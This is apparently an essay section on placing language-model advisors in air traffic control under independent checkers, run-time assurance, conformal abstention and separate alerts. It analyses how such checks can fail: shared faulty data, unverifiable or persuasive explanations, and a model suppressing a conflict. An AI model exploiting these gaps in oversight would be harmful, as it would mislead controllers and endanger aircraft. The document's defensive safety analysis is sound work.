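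Using a second language model as the checker is risky. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, describe an experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange toy blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. When a conventional program checked each plan and sent back the errors, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 88. When GPT-4 judged plans itself, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. Newer models would probably judge better, but the conventional program accepts only plans that follow the puzzle's rules and reach the goal.

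### One conflict, step by step

Take the two airliners at 35,000 feet on crossing tracks, with a conventional alert two minutes before they lose their required separation. An advisor with independent checks could work like this:

1. The alert appears on the controller's screen immediately, and a timer starts.
2. A solver, which is an ordinary program that searches for conflict-free paths, generates five candidate maneuvers, for example two climbs, a descent and two turns.
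3. The language model reads the candidates along with the weather report and the pilots' requests. It returns the number of one candidate and a short reason.
4. A fixed-rule checker predicts the paths of all nearby aircraft. It rejects the choice if any two would come too close, if the path enters closed airspace, or if the aircraft can't climb that fast.
5. If the choice passes within ten seconds of the alert, the controller sees it. Otherwise she sees the alert alone.

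Conventional solvers already exist for air traffic control. *Solution space path planning* (2026) describes one that plans conflict-free routes for en route controllers in real time. The program in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) tries known strategies in a fixed order, simulates all the aircraft forward in time, and alerts the human controllers if it finds no safe plan.

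The solver's candidates should already be safe, but the final check is necessary because traffic can change while the model is working, the model can return the wrong number, and the solver can have a bug. The software should also take the instruction on the screen from the solver's list, not from the model's text, so that the model can't change "climb to 36,000 feet" to 37,000.

The timer has to run outside the model and discard late answers. At the speed in this example, an aircraft flies more than five miles in 40 seconds, so a maneuver that was safe when the model received the list may no longer be safe. *Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) deals with the same problem in self-driving cars by giving each of the model's choices conditions that determine how long it stays valid, when to abort it, and what to do instead. A recommended climb could likewise expire after 20 seconds,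 or as soon as an aircraft above begins to descend. Withdrawing advice has a drawback, though, because the controller may already be giving the instruction.

Designers can also save time by giving the model less to do. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026) treats delay as part of the safety problem. A small, fast image model first rules out clearly unsuitable ground, and the large model assesses only the difficult places that remain.

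When the advisor fails, the controller still gets the alert she would have had without it. But if she has learned to wait for the advisor's recommendation, she has ten fewer seconds to respond.

### Run-time assurance

Aircraft engineers call this approach run-time assurance. They limit what a complex function can do while it runs, instead of proving beforehand that it always behaves well. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, from the late 1990s. A high-performance controller that has not been fully verified operates the aircraft, while a monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to violate a safety limit. If so, a decision module hands control to a simpler, verified backup, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains.

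The standards body ASTM developed a version of this for aviation, mainly for drones. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, calls the unverified part the "complex function" and the backup the "recovery function". It also includes an input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor uses it.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe two requirements from the drafting of this edition that would matter for an advisor. First, the parts that limit the complex function need the same assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If unsafe advice called for AL2, the developer would have to build the checker to AL2, but not the language model. Second, every condition in which the complex function operates must have a monitor that can detect misbehavior and a recovery function that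 can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the developer must add it or exclude that condition.

The standard also allows the complex function to be upgraded after approval with few changes to the approval. That would help with language models, which are updated frequently. But an unchanged checker guarantees only the properties it checks, so a new model could still choose worse options among the safe ones, or write more persuasive explanations that make controllers less careful.

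Results from aviation research are encouraging. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes software that checks a neural network's commands as they come and keeps a safe plan in reserve. In the paper's case study, neural networks used with this software were proved to keep groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof holds for aircraft that move as the mathematical model assumes.

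Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft, with monitors that switch to a safe alternative when they detect unsafe behavior. Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the system stayed safe during the demonstration, which was based on the 2017 edition of ASTM's standard, despite defects in the network. NASA has also flight-tested drones with safety software that runs independently of the autopilot (Ancel, 2024).

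These systems control a vehicle, and their recovery function can act on it directly, for example by stopping a taxiing aircraft. An advisor's checker can only withhold advice, which leaves the two airliners on converging tracks until the controller acts. ASTM allows a human to serve as the recovery function and considers that its standard may apply to ground systems, so it doesn't rule out using the controller this way. But she then needs enough time to resolve the conflict. In the two-minute example, she needs about 25 seconds to find her own solution and another 60 for the radio exchange and the climb. The software would have to stop relying on the model at least 85 seconds before the loss of separation, and preferably earlier.

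### Models that only filter or rank

DLR has tried the solver-and-model combination for air traffic control. Solvers usually optimize a fixed formula, but controllers' preferences change with the situation. In *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution* (2025), Berro, Deligiannaki and colleagues therefore had a language model filter and sort a solver's options according to rules in ordinary language. One rule might be "prefer turns to climbs". The model succeeded in most of the small, artificial test cases, but its failures revealed several limitations.

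DLR's *ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface* demonstrates the method in a simulator. The software detects a conflict, lists solutions, filters and sorts them, and schedules the commands for the best one. DLR tested it with two versions of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

If all the options are safe, a sorting mistake only wastes some fuel or frustrates the controller. A filtering mistake can be more serious. Suppose a controller writes that one flight must not climb because its crew has reported a cabin pressure problem. If the model misses that rule, it leaves a dangerous climb on the list, and a checker that checks only the distances between aircraft will accept the climb.

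Even so, this arrangement is much safer than letting a model choose actions unchecked. Sharifi and colleagues did that with simulated drones, which still had many near collisions after the model was fine-tuned.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), a study of boats, better measures what a model can add. It used 40 harbor scenes, each with a hazard such as a fire, a person in the water or a flag that warns of divers. Ordinary software removed every path that left the water, and an image-reading model then chose one of the remaining paths or stayed in place. At least 11 people had marked the acceptable choices in each scene.

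| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the best choices | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, majority of three runs | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, majority of three runs | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
| Always stay in place | 45% | 38% | Almost none |
| Always take the path farthest to the right | 50% | 13% | Almost none |

The model did better than the simple rules, although 40 scenes are too few to measure the difference precisely (the 95% confidence interval for the 68% is 52% to 80%). In about a third of the scenes, GPT-5 chose a path that the raters had not agreed was acceptable. All the paths stayed on the water, which the software could check, but it couldn't recognize a diver's flag.

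### When the advisor should give no advice

An advisor can also abstain, or give no recommendation, when the model is unsure. This requires a useful measure of how sure the model is. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the recommendations it makes with a stated confidence of 90% are right. Developers can't assume that a language model is calibrated, so they have to compare its confidence with its accuracy on many cases.

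Conformal prediction can turn even a poorly calibrated confidence score into a guarantee. Suppose experts have marked the right option in 99 past conflicts. For each conflict, the developer calculates a score that is higher when the model gave the right option a lower probability, such as 1 minus that probability. The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With *n* past cases and an accepted miss rate *α*, the threshold *τ* is the score in position (1 – *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. For *α* = 10%, this is the 90th of the 99 scores.

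In a new conflict, the software keeps every option whose score is at most *τ*. If *τ* is 0.7, it keeps the options to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. The guarantee is

*P*(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 – *α*.

The 90% guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the 99 old ones are equally likely to have come in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 in 90% of cases. The advisor could recommend an option if only one remains and otherwise abstain. Samani and Atkeson describe a robot planner, KnowNo, that works this way and asks its user when several actions remain.

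This method works well on a solver's short list, but free text is much harder because a right answer can take many forms, as *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes.

The guarantee covers all conflicts, including those where the advisor abstains, so it doesn't limit how often the displayed advice is wrong. Suppose the software keeps the right option in 900 of 1,000 conflicts, and the advisor gives advice in the 400 where only one option remains. If all 100 misses are among those 400, a quarter of the advice is wrong. An authority should therefore ask for a limit on the error rate of the displayed advice. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that controls this rate directly.

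The guarantee is also an average over conditions, so even a correctly calculated guarantee can fail when the mix of conditions changes. Suppose 10% of the past conflicts involved thunderstorms, and the software keeps the right option in 95% of clear-weather conflicts but only 45% of those with storms. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. In a week when half the conflicts involve storms, it falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%.

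Researchers have proposed corrections. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, which brought coverage closer to the promised level on exam questions from unfamiliar subjects. The methods in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) adjust to a changed mix of known groups, and they restored coverage on artificial data where the standard method had lost it. Neither correction can help much with a new type of aircraft or procedure that resembles nothing in the records.

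An advisor could also use feedback during operation to adjust its threshold for abstaining, as in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025). In air traffic control, however, rejected recommendations provide no such feedback, and some of the feedback from accepted ones would come from real mistakes in live traffic.

### Faults that the model and the checker share

The case for a separate checker depends on multiplying two error rates. If 2% of the model's proposals are unsafe and the checker misses 1% of those, the share that gets through is

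0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002,

or two in 10,000. At 500 proposals a day, that is one unsafe recommendation every ten days. This holds only if the checker's misses are unrelated to the model's errors, so that it misses 1% of the proposals the model actually gets wrong.

Faulty surveillance data can break this assumption. Suppose an aircraft's transponder reports an altitude 1,000 feet too high. The solver offers a maneuver that takes another aircraft through the first one's true altitude, the model recommends it, and the checker accepts it because all three use the same wrong number. If such faults cause about 19% of the unsafe proposals and hide them all from the checker, its overall miss rate rises from 1% to about 20%. Then

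0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004,

or 40 in 10,000. That is two unsafe recommendations a day, 20 times as many as before, though neither the model nor the checker's code has changed. The controller may not catch them either, since her display shows the same altitude.

A test with clean data would still give the reassuring figure of 1%. Testers should therefore insert wrong altitudes, late radar updates and missing aircraft, and measure the checker's miss rate on the resulting proposals.

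Separate data sources help, but they may not be fully independent. For example, radar and the aircraft's satellite-based broadcasts provide different measurements of horizontal position, but both normally get pressure altitude from the same onboard instruments. The checker can at least look for signs of a fault, such as an altitude that jumps by 1,000 feet between two updates.

Shared software is just as much of a problem, because a checker that predicts climbs with the same program as the solver will repeat the solver's mistakes. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failures is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defense against it is to use different designs. Language models can share faults too. In one study of molecule design that Samani and Atkeson describe, every model tested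 underestimated the same quantity, so giving some models more weight than others could not remove the error.

### What a checker can't cover

A checker can catch only errors that break a rule someone can write and that show up in its data. Rules for minimum distances, closed airspace and climb performance are easy to write, but much of what controllers care about is not easy to express as a rule.

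Free-text explanations are even harder to check. The model might recommend a safe climb "because the aircraft above is descending" when that aircraft is level. The checker would accept the climb, but the controller would have a false picture of the traffic, which could affect her next decision. EASA has the idea that a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. Even if that idea extended to advisors, it would cover the climb but not the explanation.

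Fluent wording also makes such sentences hard to doubt. Ghazanfari and colleagues found that giving models a transcript of another flight made eight of nine sound more like real controllers but didn't improve the ratings of their replies. In the harbor study, models that had missed the hazard sometimes still gave sensible general advice, such as to slow down. It would be safer for ordinary software to write the explanation from the checker's numbers, for example "climb to 36,000 feet; nearest traffic at that level 12 miles away". This gives up some of the model's flexibility but lets a program verify every word.

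A checker can also reject so much that the advisor becomes useless. Suppose 980 of 1,000 proposals are safe and 20 are unsafe.

| Setting of the checker | Unsafe proposals that pass | Safe proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normal margin: misses 1% of unsafe proposals, rejects 10% of safe ones | 0.2 | 882 |
| Wide margin: misses 0.1% of unsafe proposals, rejects 60% of safe ones | 0.02 | 392 |

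With the wide margin, unsafe advice is ten times rarer, but the controller gets help in fewer than four conflicts out of ten. The check would probably reject advice most often in crowded airspace, where she needs help most. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which studies checks on the actions of AI agents, recommends reporting the two sides of this trade-off separately. Developers can then set a minimum level of safety and choose the setting that meets it and lets through the largest number of correct actions.

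Finally, a checker can test only what the model proposes, so if the model fails to mention a conflict, the checker has nothing to reject. The conventional alert should therefore run independently of the model, which should have no way to delay or suppress it. The same applies when the model abstains, because the absence of a recommendation must never look like a statement that no conflict exists.

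### Does the model still add anything?

If the solver finds the safe maneuvers and the checker confirms them, the language model may be unnecessary. Choosing among them by a fixed ranking, such as "turns first, then descents, then climbs", takes almost no time and is much easier to certify. The safety of the whole system doesn't show that the model is useful, since the system might be just as safe without it.

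Examples from other fields show that a model can measurably improve performance while conventional software keeps control. Samani and Atkeson describe a household robot that used a language model's knowledge of where people usually keep things. When a standard probability calculation combined this knowledge with the robot's own observations, planning and carrying out tasks took 62.7% less time in simulation. When the model updated the robot's beliefs directly, the robot failed in three of five trials. In another example, an optimizer tested a model's suggestions against measurements and ignored the unhelpful ones. Where the suggestions helped, it did as well as an optimizer that always used them, and where they hurt, it did better.

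For air traffic control, the equivalent experiment would give two groups of controllers the same solver and checker, with a fixed ranking for one group and the model's ranking for the other. A third group would have only the alert. No published study appears to have done this with working controllers. If the fixed ranking did as well as the model's, the developer should leave the model out, because it adds delay and a new source of error for no benefit.

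The model seems most likely to perform better in this comparison when important information comes in words, such as a crew's report of a sick passenger or a pilot's description of ice at a certain altitude. The checker can verify the least in these same cases. It can confirm that a descent is clear of other aircraft, but not that the model interpreted the report correctly.
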